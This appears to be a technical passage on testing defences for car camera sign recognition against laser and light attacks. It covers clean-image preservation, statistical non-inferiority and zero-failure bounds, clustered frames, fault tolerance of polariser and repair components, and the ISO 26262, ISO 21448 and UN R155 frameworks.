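Not every such drop should count as a failure, because confidence means different things in different models. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, two classifiers read every image of a speed-limit sign correctly when the infrared display was off, with average confidence of 99.95% and 67.24%. A threshold of 70% would suit the first classifier but discard many correct answers from the second.

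A drop in confidence is better treated as a warning. If a defence brings the confidence for many clean images close to the threshold, researchers should test it on harder clean images, such as distant signs or signs at dusk. If the drop matters, the system will get some of those images wrong that it labelled correctly without the defence. A correct label with a confidence below the threshold should count as wrong, since the car will ignore it.

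### The same sign, 15 metres later

Whether a 15-metre delay matters depends on how much distance the car had to spare. The table shows the average deceleration a car needs to stop at a sign from 50 km/h if braking starts half a second after recognition. About 3 m/s² is comfortable, and 7 m/s² is close to an emergency stop.

| First recognised without the defence | Braking needed | First recognised with the defence | Braking needed |
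|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.8 m/s² | 45 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.9 m/s² | 25 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 7.4 m/s² | 5 m | Passes the sign before braking |

The delay is harmless in the first row, unpleasant in the second and dangerous in the third. It matters less for a speed limit, which the cars that Wang and colleagues tested would have shown at the same moment despite the delay, provided they had read the sign before passing it.

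A reasonable rule is to count a sign as preserved if the model recognises it early enough for the car to respond without braking hard. Testers should also report the change in recognition distance, because the rule depends on speed, road grip and the kind of sign.

Even a little blur from a defence can delay the point at which a car reads a sign. In *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025) calculated how large signs appear to a camera behind the windscreen of a Cadillac. A speed sign 25 centimetres wide spans 23 pixels at 51 metres and 32 pixels at 38 metres. If a defence blurs the image enough that the model needs 32 pixels instead of 23 to read the sign, the car must get 13 metres closer before it can do so.

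### Control images can't stand in for clean ones

A control image contains injected light. If a defence successfully removes that light, the image becomes closer to a clean one, so its label should stay correct. A clean image has no injected light to remove, so any change the defence makes to it is a side effect.

Laser Shield's perfect preservation rate comes from control images that all had the laser present to guide the polariser to a suitable angle.

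Control images are still worth testing, because they show whether a defence can turn a harmless lamp into a harmful one.

### Half the light

An ideal polariser halves the intensity of unpolarised light, and real ones absorb a little more. In daylight the camera can compensate with a longer exposure. At night the exposure may already be near its limit, in which case the images will have more motion blur or more noise.

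Doubling the exposure time doubles the motion blur. For example, suppose a car with the camera that Bar-Shalom and colleagues modelled, which has about 82 pixels per degree, passes a sign three metres to its side at 50 km/h. When the sign is 15 metres ahead, its image moves about 8 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure and 17 pixels during a 20-millisecond exposure. A 25-centimetre sign is only about 79 pixels wide at that distance. These figures are calculated. The tolerance for blur in *SS-SFR* may not extend to small digits.

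The alternative is to double the gain (by 6 dB), which amplifies noise as well as the picture. Halving the light also reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by about 29% when the random arrival of photons is the main source of noise.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues at General Motors measured how much noise a detector tolerates. They simulated four lens openings, the smallest letting in 28% as much light as the largest, and added noise that matched a real camera's at several gain levels. The size of the opening made no significant difference to how precisely the detector found signs and traffic lights. Noise had a weak effect up to 40 dB of gain and a clearly harmful one at 48 dB. These results suggest that a polariser should have little effect on detection on most roads, but a camera that already needs 42 dB at night would need 48 dB with a polariser, enough gain for noise to clearly harm detection.

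Real losses could be larger, because the researchers trained a new network for each combination of opening and gain, whereas a carmaker that adds a polariser may keep its old software. They also measured the camera's noise with the lens covered, which leaves out the noise from the light itself. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) kept the detector fixed and changed only how the camera chose its exposure. The detector's average precision was 49.6 with a method that limited noise and 44.3 with ordinary automatic exposure. Noise especially harmed the detection of small objects, which for a car would include distant signs.

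### Infrared filters at night

An infrared-cut filter blocks light that some cameras use to see in the dark. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* warns that this can make a camera less reliable, but doesn't measure by how much.

The loss from the filter should depend on what lights the road. LED headlights and street lamps emit very little near-infrared light, so the filter removes little that the camera could have used, but halogen headlights emit a lot. The filter would defeat the purpose of a night-vision camera with its own infrared lamp, because it would block nearly all of that lamp's light. A test on clean images therefore has to include night scenes under each kind of lighting the car will meet.

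### Polarised light in ordinary scenes

Sunlight is unpolarised when it leaves the sun, but scattering in the air and reflection from smooth surfaces partly polarise it. A polariser therefore changes some parts of an ordinary scene more than others. Zhang and colleagues leave out this effect by treating daylight as unpolarised.

Glare from a wet road is mostly horizontally polarised. For a smooth film of water and a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the standard equations for reflection predict that a horizontal polariser passes about three times as much glare as a vertical one from a point five metres ahead. The ratio falls to about 1.7 at 10 metres and 1.3 at 20 metres. Blocking the glare with a vertical polariser might reveal lane markings, but it also alters the reflections of headlights and traffic lights, and the model may have been trained on images in which those reflections were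 unaltered.

Reflections from upright windows are mostly vertically polarised, so a filter angled to suppress glare from the road lets them through. Blue sky is most strongly polarised at right angles to the sun, and looks darker or lighter as the filter turns. An LCD screen can look completely black through the filter, as drivers with polarised sunglasses sometimes notice. Electronic road signs usually use LEDs, so they should stay visible.

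The windscreen can also add patterns to the image. Stress in the glass changes the polarisation of light by an amount that varies with the light's colour and where it passes through the glass. If the incoming light is already polarised, as skylight can be, a polariser behind the glass can turn these differences into visible bands or spots. Zhang and colleagues tested none of these effects, and the size of the effects in a car would have to be measured with the actual windscreen and camera.

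### Laser Shield when there is no laser

Laser Shield's search for the lowest RGB energy does not check whether a laser is present, so it still picks an angle on a clean scene. Any polarised light in the scene will influence that choice. This is an inference from the published algorithm, not something Zhang and colleagues observed.

Suppose an LCD screen fills 10% of a single-colour picture with a brightness of 200, and unpolarised light fills the rest with a brightness of 100. An ideal polariser lowers the unpolarised light to 50 at every angle, so that light adds 0.9 × 50², or 2,250, to the average energy per pixel. The screen adds 0.1 × 200², or 4,000, when the filter lines up with its polarisation, and nothing when the filter is at right angles to it. If the search includes the right angle, it will choose it because the total energy is lowest there, and the screen will turn black. This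 matters if the screen shows a lane closure, but hardly matters if it shows an advertisement.

On a wet road, the search for a polariser angle would tend to remove glare, but under a clear sky it might darken the sky instead. If the scene contains no polarised light, the angle makes no optical difference, and noise or movement determines which angle the search selects. The same sign could look slightly different from one search to the next as the background changes.

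A possible remedy is to turn the filter only when the energy varies with angle more than it does in ordinary scenes. The filter would then stay at a fixed, predictable angle for most clean images, but a weak laser might fail to trigger the search. Choosing the threshold would require measurements from clean images of roads in rain, in sunshine and at night, which the LAPA dataset doesn't contain.

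## Testing that clean-image behaviour is preserved

To show that a defence preserves function, testers have to show that it hardly ever makes the model misread a sign it would otherwise have read. Proving that an error is rare takes thousands of images, and each one needs a partner taken without the defence. A complete test has six steps:

1. Before collecting data, fix the largest acceptable loss, the rule for scoring an answer and the confidence threshold.
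2. Choose scenes that cover the conditions the car will meet, and keep them apart from the images used to tune the defence.
3. Record each scene with the defence and twice without it, because some answers change by chance.
4. Keep clean images and control images in separate sets.
5. Count the newly wrong images, and count the newly right ones separately.
6. Give the preservation rate with a confidence interval for each set and each condition, and compare the interval with the loss fixed in step 1.

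### How much loss to permit

Statisticians call the permitted loss a margin. Researchers who choose it after seeing the results can always find one that their defence meets. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses a margin of 2 percentage points for accuracy, because 2,000 test items can't measure accuracy much more precisely. It recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review.

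If a car passes 50 signs a day and has one chance to read each, a 2% margin allows about one newly misread sign a day, and a 0.1% margin allows one every 20 days. A carmaker might accept a 2% margin for parking signs but probably not for stop signs, so the margin can differ by type of sign.

Small losses within the allowed margin can also add up over time. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes this problem in medicine, where each new treatment may be slightly worse than the one before and still pass its trial. Likewise, if each of five updates to defence software loses 0.5% compared with the previous version, the total loss can approach 2.5% even though every update passed. Testers can avoid this by comparing every version with the original undefended model.

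### Pairing pictures when the defence is a filter

Testers can easily make paired comparisons for software that repairs images, because they can run the same recording with and without it. If the software uses earlier frames, testers have to run the whole sequence. A physical filter changes the light before the camera records it, so every pair needs two recordings.

The simplest method is to photograph a static scene with and without the filter, as Zhang and colleagues did for their laser-lit scenes. The camera doesn't move, so the pictures line up. Outdoors, the light may change between pictures, so testers can take an unfiltered picture before and after each filtered one and discard the set if the two unfiltered pictures differ too much in brightness. However, a static scene has no motion blur and doesn't test whether a rotating filter can find the right angle while the car is moving.

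A beam splitter (a partly reflecting mirror) sends the same view to two cameras at the same moment, one with the filter and one without, so the comparison also works on a moving car. Each camera gets at most half the light, and a polariser halves that again, which makes night images noisier than they would be in a real car. Many beam splitters also reflect light of one polarisation direction more than another, which would distort the result for a polariser. Testers therefore need a splitter that treats all polarisation directions equally, and should check that it does.

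Twin cameras mounted side by side each receive the full light, but they see the scene from slightly different places. If they are 10 centimetres apart and have the resolution of the camera that Bar-Shalom and colleagues modelled, an object 10 metres away shifts by about 47 pixels against the distant background between the two images, and one 50 metres away by about 9. This rarely matters for a sign's label, although a post may hide part of the sign from only one camera. The cameras may also differ in focus and noise, and they look through different parts of the windscreen. Moving the filter to the other camera halfway through the test cancels much of the effect of these differences.

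With any of these methods, testers should leave automatic exposure on, because the car will use it. They should also make one set of pairs in which neither picture is filtered. Noise always differs between two pictures, so even without the filter the model may read a barely legible sign correctly in one and misread it in the other. Suppose the model reads the signs in 9,800 images correctly, but misreads 40 of them in a second unfiltered recording. If it misreads 60 with the filter, the filter is responsible for only about 20 of those errors. The standard error of that difference is about 10 if the two counts are independent, so the results should include both counts.

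### Why a simulated filter is not enough

Zhang and colleagues simulated their polariser with this formula:

simulated image = clip(scene + (1 − T) × laser light)

T is the share of the laser light that the filter removes. A clean image has no laser light, so the simulated image is identical to the scene for any value of T. The preservation rate on clean images would therefore always be 100%, regardless of the model.

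A better simulation could halve the brightness and add noise, but it couldn't show which reflections a polariser would remove from a wet road, because an ordinary photograph doesn't record the polarisation of the light. Testers would also have to guess how much the filter's glass blurs the picture and whether light bounces between the filter and the lens. A simulation can help them choose scenes, but they need a real filter to measure the loss.

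### Sixty new errors behind a difference of five

Suppose testers record 10,000 clean images. The undefended model gets 9,800 right and the defended model gets 9,795 right.

| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model right | 9,740 | 60 | 9,800 |
| Undefended model wrong | 55 | 145 | 200 |
| Total | 9,795 | 205 | 10,000 |

Accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, from 98.00% to 97.95%, because 55 newly correct images nearly offset the 60 that become incorrect. Of the 9,800 images that were originally correct, 9,740 remain so, which gives a preservation rate of 99.39%.

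Software developers have the same problem when they replace one model with another. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the term "negative flip" for an image that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They trained the same network, ResNet-152, twice from different random starting points. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those were negative flips, the second copy would get 5.2% of all images newly wrong, or 6.6% of the images the first copy got right. The preservation rate would then be 93.4%, even though accuracy had not changed.

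This matters for defences that retrain the model, because some of the new errors come from the retraining itself. Testers can find out how many by retraining the model without attacked images and counting the new errors again. Yan and colleagues also reduced these errors by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one got right. In a test with a smaller network, this lowered negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

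To compare datasets, they divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the example with 10,000 images, the expected rate is 98% × 2.05% = 2.01% and the measured rate is 0.60%, so the ratio is about 30%. For the smaller network trained twice without the imitation step, the ratio was 30.5%. The defence in the example therefore changes which images the model gets wrong about as much as retraining from scratch does, which is a poor result for a filter that doesn't change the model.

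A small change in accuracy is weak evidence that behaviour is preserved, because new errors can be offset by corrected ones. *MUSCLE* (2024), which studied updates to language models, found more negative flips (cases that were right before the update and wrong after it) when an update improved performance only slightly. Cao and colleagues measured a change of less than 0.5% when SafeSign processed authentic signs, but this can't be converted into a preservation rate because they don't report how many signs became newly wrong.

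Errors on control images need to be counted separately because they have a different meaning. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes ordinary negative flips from robustness negative flips, in which the old model withstands an attack and the new one doesn't. A control image that only the new model gets wrong is a robustness negative flip.

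### "No significant difference" is not preservation

McNemar's test is a common way to compare two sets of right and wrong answers on the same images. It uses only the images on which one model is right and the other is wrong. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the basic version:

z = (newly wrong − newly right) ÷ √(newly wrong + newly right)

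In the example, z = 5 ÷ √115 = 0.47, which gives a p-value of 0.64. If new errors and corrections were equally likely, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time, so the difference is far from statistically significant.

The test does not show that the defence preserves function, because it only compares the number of new errors with the number of corrections. If the defence had made 200 new errors and corrected all 200 original errors, z would be 0 and the p-value would be 1, but the model would have lost one in 49 of its original correct answers.

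A small test can also miss a one-sided loss. Suppose a defence introduces four new errors in 100 images and corrects none. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version instead, because the exact one is too cautious and often misses real differences. Mid-p gives 0.063. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level, even though the model now gets wrong at least 4% of the images it previously got right.

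Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the assumption of no effect but never for it. Researchers often overlook this. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim was based on a test that had failed to find a difference.

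*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates how risky this is. In its example, a new model is 0.20 worse than the old one, four times the permitted 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that accepts the new model unless the data show harm would accept it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a rule that requires the data to rule out excessive harm.

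### A non-inferiority test

The stricter rule is called a non-inferiority test. It starts by assuming that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the defence passes only if the data rule that out. Testers calculate an upper confidence limit for the loss and check that it is below the margin.

Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the difference in accuracy. If b is the share of all n images that are newly wrong and c the share that are newly right, then:

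standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n)

In the example, b is 0.0060 and c is 0.0055, so the standard error is 0.107 percentage points. The upper limit at one-sided 95% confidence is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.107, or 0.23 points, so the defence passes if the accuracy margin is 0.5 points. For small samples, Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a refined version, which becomes McNemar's test when the margin is zero.

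But a test of accuracy still lets corrections make up for new errors. A test of preservation has to use the 60 newly wrong images out of the 9,800 that the undefended model got right. That is a loss of 0.61%, with exact one-sided 95% limits of about 0.49% and 0.76%. The verdict depends on the margin:

| Permitted loss of correct answers | Verdict on 60 out of 9,800 |
|---|---|
| 1% | Passes, because the upper limit is 0.76% |
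| 0.7% | Undecided, because the margin lies between the limits |
| 0.4% | Fails, because even the lower limit is 0.49% |

With a half-point margin, the same defence passes on accuracy and can't pass on preservation.

If the result is undecided, more images are needed. If the new model clearly fails, *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* recommends keeping the old one. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes the same approach and its need for separate test data. Keeping the old model is an easy choice when the new one is merely an upgrade, but when the new one is a defence, rejecting it leaves the camera unprotected. A carmaker would have to weigh extra errors on every drive against attacks that most cars will never meet.

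### When no image is newly wrong

A defence may come through a test without a single new error, but its true loss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is r, the chance of seeing no newly wrong image among n independent ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and also uses it in reverse to plan the size of a trial. To claim a loss rate below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 independent images with no new errors. Only images that the undefended model gets right count, so testing a model with 98% accuracy requires about 3,060 clean images.

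The number rises quickly if the defence makes even a few errors:

| Newly wrong images | Images needed to claim a loss below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

Three thousand images is the minimum, and a good defence could easily fail a test of that size. If its true loss rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of processing all 3,000 images without an error. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Testers who expect a few errors should plan a larger test and fix the number of errors allowed in advance, because adding images until the result looks good would make the confidence level meaningless.

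The exposure filter that Domeke and colleagues tested rejected no clean exposures. If they checked 756 clean sets, the same number as their attacked sets, then by the same formula the true rejection rate could be up to 0.4%, even in simulated night scenes like theirs.

### What LAPA's control set can show

Laser Shield's perfect preservation rate comes from the LAPA dataset. Zhang and colleagues write that its 27 laser-lit scenes split roughly evenly into successful and failed attacks, and they used the failed ones as control images, so there were about 13 controls. If Laser Shield preserved all 13, the 95% upper confidence limit for its loss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or 21%. The shortcut 3 ÷ n gives 23%, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30.

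The published percentages suggest a different split. The three methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with Laser Shield had preservation rates of 88.9%, 88.9% and 83.4%. No whole number of scenes out of 13 or 14 gives these figures, but 16 out of 18 is 88.9% and 15 out of 18 is 83.3%. Another 9 attacked scenes would fit the success rates and bring the total to 27. This split is an inference, and it doesn't match the even split that the researchers describe. With 18 control scenes, the upper limit would be 15%.

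Eighteen scenes are also too few to distinguish the methods statistically. If Laser Shield got all 18 right and the diffusion model got 15, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25.

Even these limits are optimistic because they assume independent scenes. LAPA's scenes all show one of three signs in the same dark laboratory. A wet road or a bright sky could change the result, and taking more photographs in the laboratory would not reveal this.

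The more serious gap is that every control scene contains laser light. The three pictures of signs alone were apparently taken without the polariser. If so, LAPA has no clean image taken through the filter, and nobody can calculate any upper limit on the loss for clean images. Even if the researchers had photographed those three signs through the filter and the classifier had read all three, the upper limit would still have been 63%.

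### Frames from the same drive

The formulas for McNemar's test, non-inferiority and zero failures all assume independent images, but neighbouring video frames show the same sign in the same light. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, which is too little driving to prove that a defence almost never fails.

Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. A rough correction divides the number of images by the design effect:

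design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of images in each cluster, and ρ measures how similar results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 9,800 images in the example come from 100 drives with 98 images each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 10.7, so the 9,800 images carry about as much information as 916 independent ones. The upper limit for the loss rises from 0.76% to about 1.2%, and the defence no longer passes with a 1% margin.

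Testers can estimate the uncertainty without knowing ρ. They draw 100 drives at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, calculate the preservation rate for that selection, and do this a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on which drives were in the test. If several drives pass the same signs, it is safer to group the images by location instead of by drive.

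Medical researchers already use non-inferiority tests that account for clustered data. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out such a test for prediction models. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a study that set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points in advance and treated all cases decided by the same pair of readers as one cluster. In vehicle-camera tests, the equivalent cluster would be a drive or a stretch of road.

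When there are no new errors, the cautious approach is to count drives instead of frames. If 20 drives produce no newly wrong image, the upper limit on the share of drives that contain at least one is 14%. Showing that the share is below 0.1% would take 3,000 drives without one.

### Night scenes and rare signs

An average over all conditions can hide a defence that works by day and fails at night. Suppose that 9,000 of the 9,800 correctly read images are from daytime and 800 from night-time, and that 50 of the 60 new errors are in the night images. The losses are:

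- by day, 10 out of 9,000, or 0.11%
- at night, 50 out of 800, or 6.25%

The overall figure of 0.61% reflects neither the 6.25% loss on night images nor the 0.11% loss on the rest, and it depends on the proportion of night images in the test set. If 20% of the images a car records are taken at night, the expected loss on the road is 0.2 × 6.25% + 0.8 × 0.11%, or 1.34%, more than twice the measured average.

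Each important condition, or stratum, therefore needs enough images for a result of its own. The strata for a polariser should include wet roads, low sun, clear sky, electronic displays and several kinds of street lighting. For an infrared filter, the type of headlight matters more. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3 ÷ n rule also applies to subgroups. If a test contains only 30 images of a rare warning sign and the defended model reads them all, the exact upper limit for that sign is still 9.5%.

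Ordinary driving won't supply enough rare signs, so testers have to seek them out. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), a study of updates to language software, suggests that developers can build a test set from critical use cases. A carmaker could do this with stop signs at dusk, temporary speed limits at roadworks and other signs that a car must not misread. Testers should keep these results separate from the overall rate because they don't describe average driving.

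If a defence has to pass in all ten conditions, testing them separately doesn't require adjusting the confidence level. A defence that loses too much performance at night has at most a 5% chance of passing the night test, however many other tests there are. But requiring ten passes makes a good defence more likely to fail overall. One with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all, so each condition needs more images than it would if it were the only test.

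The weaker rule, which accepts a defence unless the data show harm, has the opposite problem. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* points out that adjusting this rule for many groups makes harm harder to detect, so a bad model passes more easily.

### Software that locates objects

A classifier gives one label per image, but a detector may report several signs, cars and pedestrians in the same frame, so a detector test should count objects. A common rule accepts a detection if the label is right, the confidence is above the car's threshold, and the reported box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. The confidence threshold must be the same with and without the defence.

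Testers count missed objects the same way as newly wrong images. They take all the real objects that the undefended model finds and count how many the defended model misses. Objects in the same frame form one cluster, because bad exposure can hide all of them.

False objects need a different measure because there is no real object to pair them with. Testers can count them per hour of the same drive, as with false alarms. They need to count both missed and false objects because a defence that makes the detector report more of everything will miss fewer pedestrians, but the car may brake for ones that don't exist.

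For recognition distance, each approach to a sign gives one pair of measurements. Suppose testers record 200 approaches to different signs with twin cameras, and the defended model recognises the signs 1.2 metres later on average, with a standard deviation of 6 metres. The upper limit for the average delay is 1.9 metres, so the model passes if the margin is 2 metres. But the average could include ten signs that the model recognised 15 metres late, and the car might have too little room to stop comfortably at some of them. Ten out of 200 is 5%, with an upper limit of about 8%. The share of signs recognised too late therefore needs its own margin.

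If the defended model never recognises a sign as the car approaches it, there is no distance to record. Such runs should count as recognition at zero metres, the point at which the car passes the sign, because leaving them out would remove the worst failures from the average.

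## Fault tolerance: misalignment, failed parts and adapting attackers

Engineers use "fault tolerance" to mean several things. It can mean that a defence still works when its setting is slightly wrong, for example when a filter stops 10 degrees from its best angle. It can also mean that a car stays safe after part of the defence breaks, or that the defence still works against an adapting attacker, who knows how it works and changes the light to defeat it.

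Misalignment, failed parts and adapting attackers need different tests. A motor's small alignment errors are roughly random, so an average over them is informative. For a failed part, tests should measure how soon the car detects the failure and what it does next. An adapting attacker looks for the worst case, so tests should measure that case rather than an average.

### What the fault tolerance rate measures

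The fault tolerance rate that Zhang and colleagues use for Laser Shield covers only inexact settings. It averages success over ten filter angles. Suppose the filter blocks a beam best at 90 degrees. Malus's law then gives the share of the laser light that remains at each angle:

| Filter angle | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° | 80° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
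| Laser light left | 100% | 97% | 88% | 75% | 59% | 41% | 25% | 12% | 3% | 0% |

A model that tolerates up to 40% of the laser light succeeds at the four angles from 60 to 90 degrees, a rate of 40%. A model that tolerates up to 75% succeeds at the seven angles from 30 to 90 degrees, a rate of 70%. Zhang and colleagues report the same two rates for individual signs, 40% for the red no-passing sign and 70% for the yellow crosswalk sign, and a rate of 60% for their whole dataset.

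The table also shows that the motor doesn't have to be precise. A filter that stops 10 degrees from the darkest angle lets through only 3% of the beam, and one that is 5 degrees off lets through less than 1%. A car that leans a few degrees in a bend therefore makes little difference. If r is the largest share of the laser light that the model can cope with, the largest angle error it tolerates is:

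tolerated error = arcsin(√r)

This gives 39 degrees for a model that copes with 40% and 60 degrees for one that copes with 75%.

The fault tolerance rate is harder to interpret, because it depends on the beam as well as on the defence. Suppose the model copes with laser light up to a brightness of 1.6, and ignore the fact that the filter also dims the sign:

| Brightness of the beam | Share the model copes with | Angles that work | Fault tolerance rate |
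|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 4 | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 7 | 70% |
| 1.7 | 94% | 8 | 80% |

The filter and the model are the same in every row, so researchers who test with weak lasers will report a higher rate. Below 1.6, the beam no longer fools the undefended model, and the scene is excluded from the calculation.

The success rate also depends on where the darkest angle lies. In the first table it is at the edge of the tested range, so the test covers only one side of it. If it were at 50 degrees, the model that copes with 40% would succeed at the seven angles from 20 to 80 degrees, raising its rate from 40% to 70%. If it were at 135 degrees, outside the range, the rate would be 0%.

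In their simulation on 500 images, Zhang and colleagues got a rate of 71%, which seems better than the 60% from the laboratory. But the two tests removed different amounts of light. The simulation removed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the laser light, an average of 60%, whereas ten evenly spaced angles remove 50% on average. Reading the simulated success rates off at the ten angles, with straight lines between the published points, gives a rate of about 56%. The simulation and the laboratory therefore agree fairly well. (The five published success rates average 69%, not 71%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.)

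A detector's alarm threshold can be set wrongly, just as the filter angle can. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* plots detections against false alarms at every threshold for its shape-counting detector. Such a curve is more useful than an average because a developer can see how many more missed detections or false alarms a wrong threshold would cause.

### When a part of the defence breaks

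If Laser Shield's motor jams, the filter stays at its current angle. If a new beam then arrives with a random polarisation, there is a 44% chance that the filter is close enough to the right angle for the model that still works when 40% of the laser light gets through. The chance is 67% for the model that still works at 75%. In half of all cases, the filter is more than 45 degrees off and makes the beam stand out more than it would with no filter.

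On ordinary roads, a jammed filter dims the scene just as a working one does, so nobody may notice the fault for months. An angle sensor on the motor would detect the jam, unless the filter has come loose from the shaft. A small polarised lamp inside the housing would test the filter itself, because the lamp's image should darken and brighten as the filter turns.

Dirt is harder to detect because the search still finds an angle of minimum brightness and stops there as usual. Mud on the front of the filter scatters laser light before it reaches the polariser, which can scramble the polarisation. If a tenth of the beam loses its polarisation this way, about half of that tenth gets through at every angle. A beam four times as bright as the sign would still be about half as bright as the sign at the best angle, compared with 0.08 times as bright through a clean filter. Dirt also blurs ordinary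 images, so the software could check for a lasting drop in contrast and issue a cleaning alert.

A repair network can fail in several ways. If it stops producing pictures, a timer can detect the gap and the car can switch to the unrepaired images. A frozen picture is more dangerous. The network's last output may stay in memory, and the vision software then keeps analysing it. After two seconds at 50 km/h, the car has moved 28 metres, but the software is still analysing the same empty road. A frame number inside each picture would reveal this fault. Damaged memory can also change the network so that it produces plausible but wrong images. The car could detect this by occasionally running a stored test image through the network and comparing the output with the expected one.

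The hardest failure to notice is a detector that stops raising alarms, because attacks are rare and a working detector is usually silent too. If a working detector wrongly flags 0.1% of signs and the car passes 50 signs a day, it raises a false alarm about every 20 days. The car would have to pass about 3,000 signs without an alarm, which takes two months, before there was only a 5% chance that a working detector would have stayed silent that long. Running the detector on a stored image of an attacked sign tests it immediately, since the image should always trigger an alarm. This tests only the software, so it would not reveal a dirty lens.

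### Fail-safe, fail-operational and the time in between

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a state without unreasonable risk, often by switching a function off and warning the driver. A fail-operational system keeps the function running, possibly with reduced performance. Switching off sign recognition may be safe enough when a person is driving, but a driverless car has to keep sensing the road at least until it has stopped.

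A car that switches to unrepaired images when image repair fails can still use its cameras, but without protection against projection attacks. This is usually a good trade-off because most drives involve no attack, but it is a poor one if the attacker caused the fault, for example by smearing dirt on the filter.

The standard also defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from the appearance of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect the fault and respond within that interval. Suppose the repaired picture freezes when a car at 50 km/h is 60 metres from a stop sign that it has not yet recognised. After 1.4 seconds the car is 40 metres away and can still brake comfortably. After 2.9 seconds it is 20 metres away and needs something close to an emergency stop. A frame-number check that reacts within a few tenths of a second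 leaves enough time, but a self-test that runs only when the car starts would miss the freeze.

A jammed polariser does no harm until someone attacks, so it need not be detected as quickly. ISO 26262 calls a fault latent if it can cause harm only together with another fault and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it. A laser attack is not a fault in this sense, but the same reasoning suggests that testing the polariser's motor once per drive may be enough.

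### Sensor limits and deliberate manipulation

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it doesn't cover the attack itself, in which a laser beam blinds a working camera. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. It requires developers to identify the conditions that expose these limits, assess the risk, test the known cases and search for unknown ones, but it excludes cybersecurity threats.

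*PaniCar* describes both an ordinary encounter with a police car's flashing emergency lights and an attacker who switches on the same kind of lamp to make a car miss an obstacle. The image may be identical in both cases, but only the ordinary encounter falls under ISO 21448.

The second belongs to UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. To get a vehicle type approved in countries that apply the regulation, a carmaker has to assess the risks, take suitable measures against them and test that the measures work. It also has to monitor attacks on its vehicles. An annex lists threats to consider, including manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Light aimed at a camera seems to fit the description, but the regulation sets no light levels for a test and no minimum success rate, so a carmaker and an approval authority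 would have to agree on both.

Carmakers may also set a different scope for the attacks they address. When told of the findings in *PaniCar*, Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment fall outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, said it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

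### Keeping the original detector as a backup

Caracetamol, the defence from *PaniCar*, keeps the original detector running beside a second one that receives frames repaired by a denoiser. The car therefore keeps every detection it would have made without the defence, even if the denoiser crashes.

How much the second detector adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of cars, the pair misses 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they miss the same cars. Some overlap is likely because the detectors share a lens and a sensor, so dirt on the lens affects both.

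The combination also keeps both detectors' false objects. If the original detector reports two an hour and the other reports three, the car may have to respond to five. If a projected pedestrian fools the original detector, it stays in the combined result even when the denoiser has removed it. Requiring both detectors to agree would remove that pedestrian, but would also discard every real object that either detector missed.

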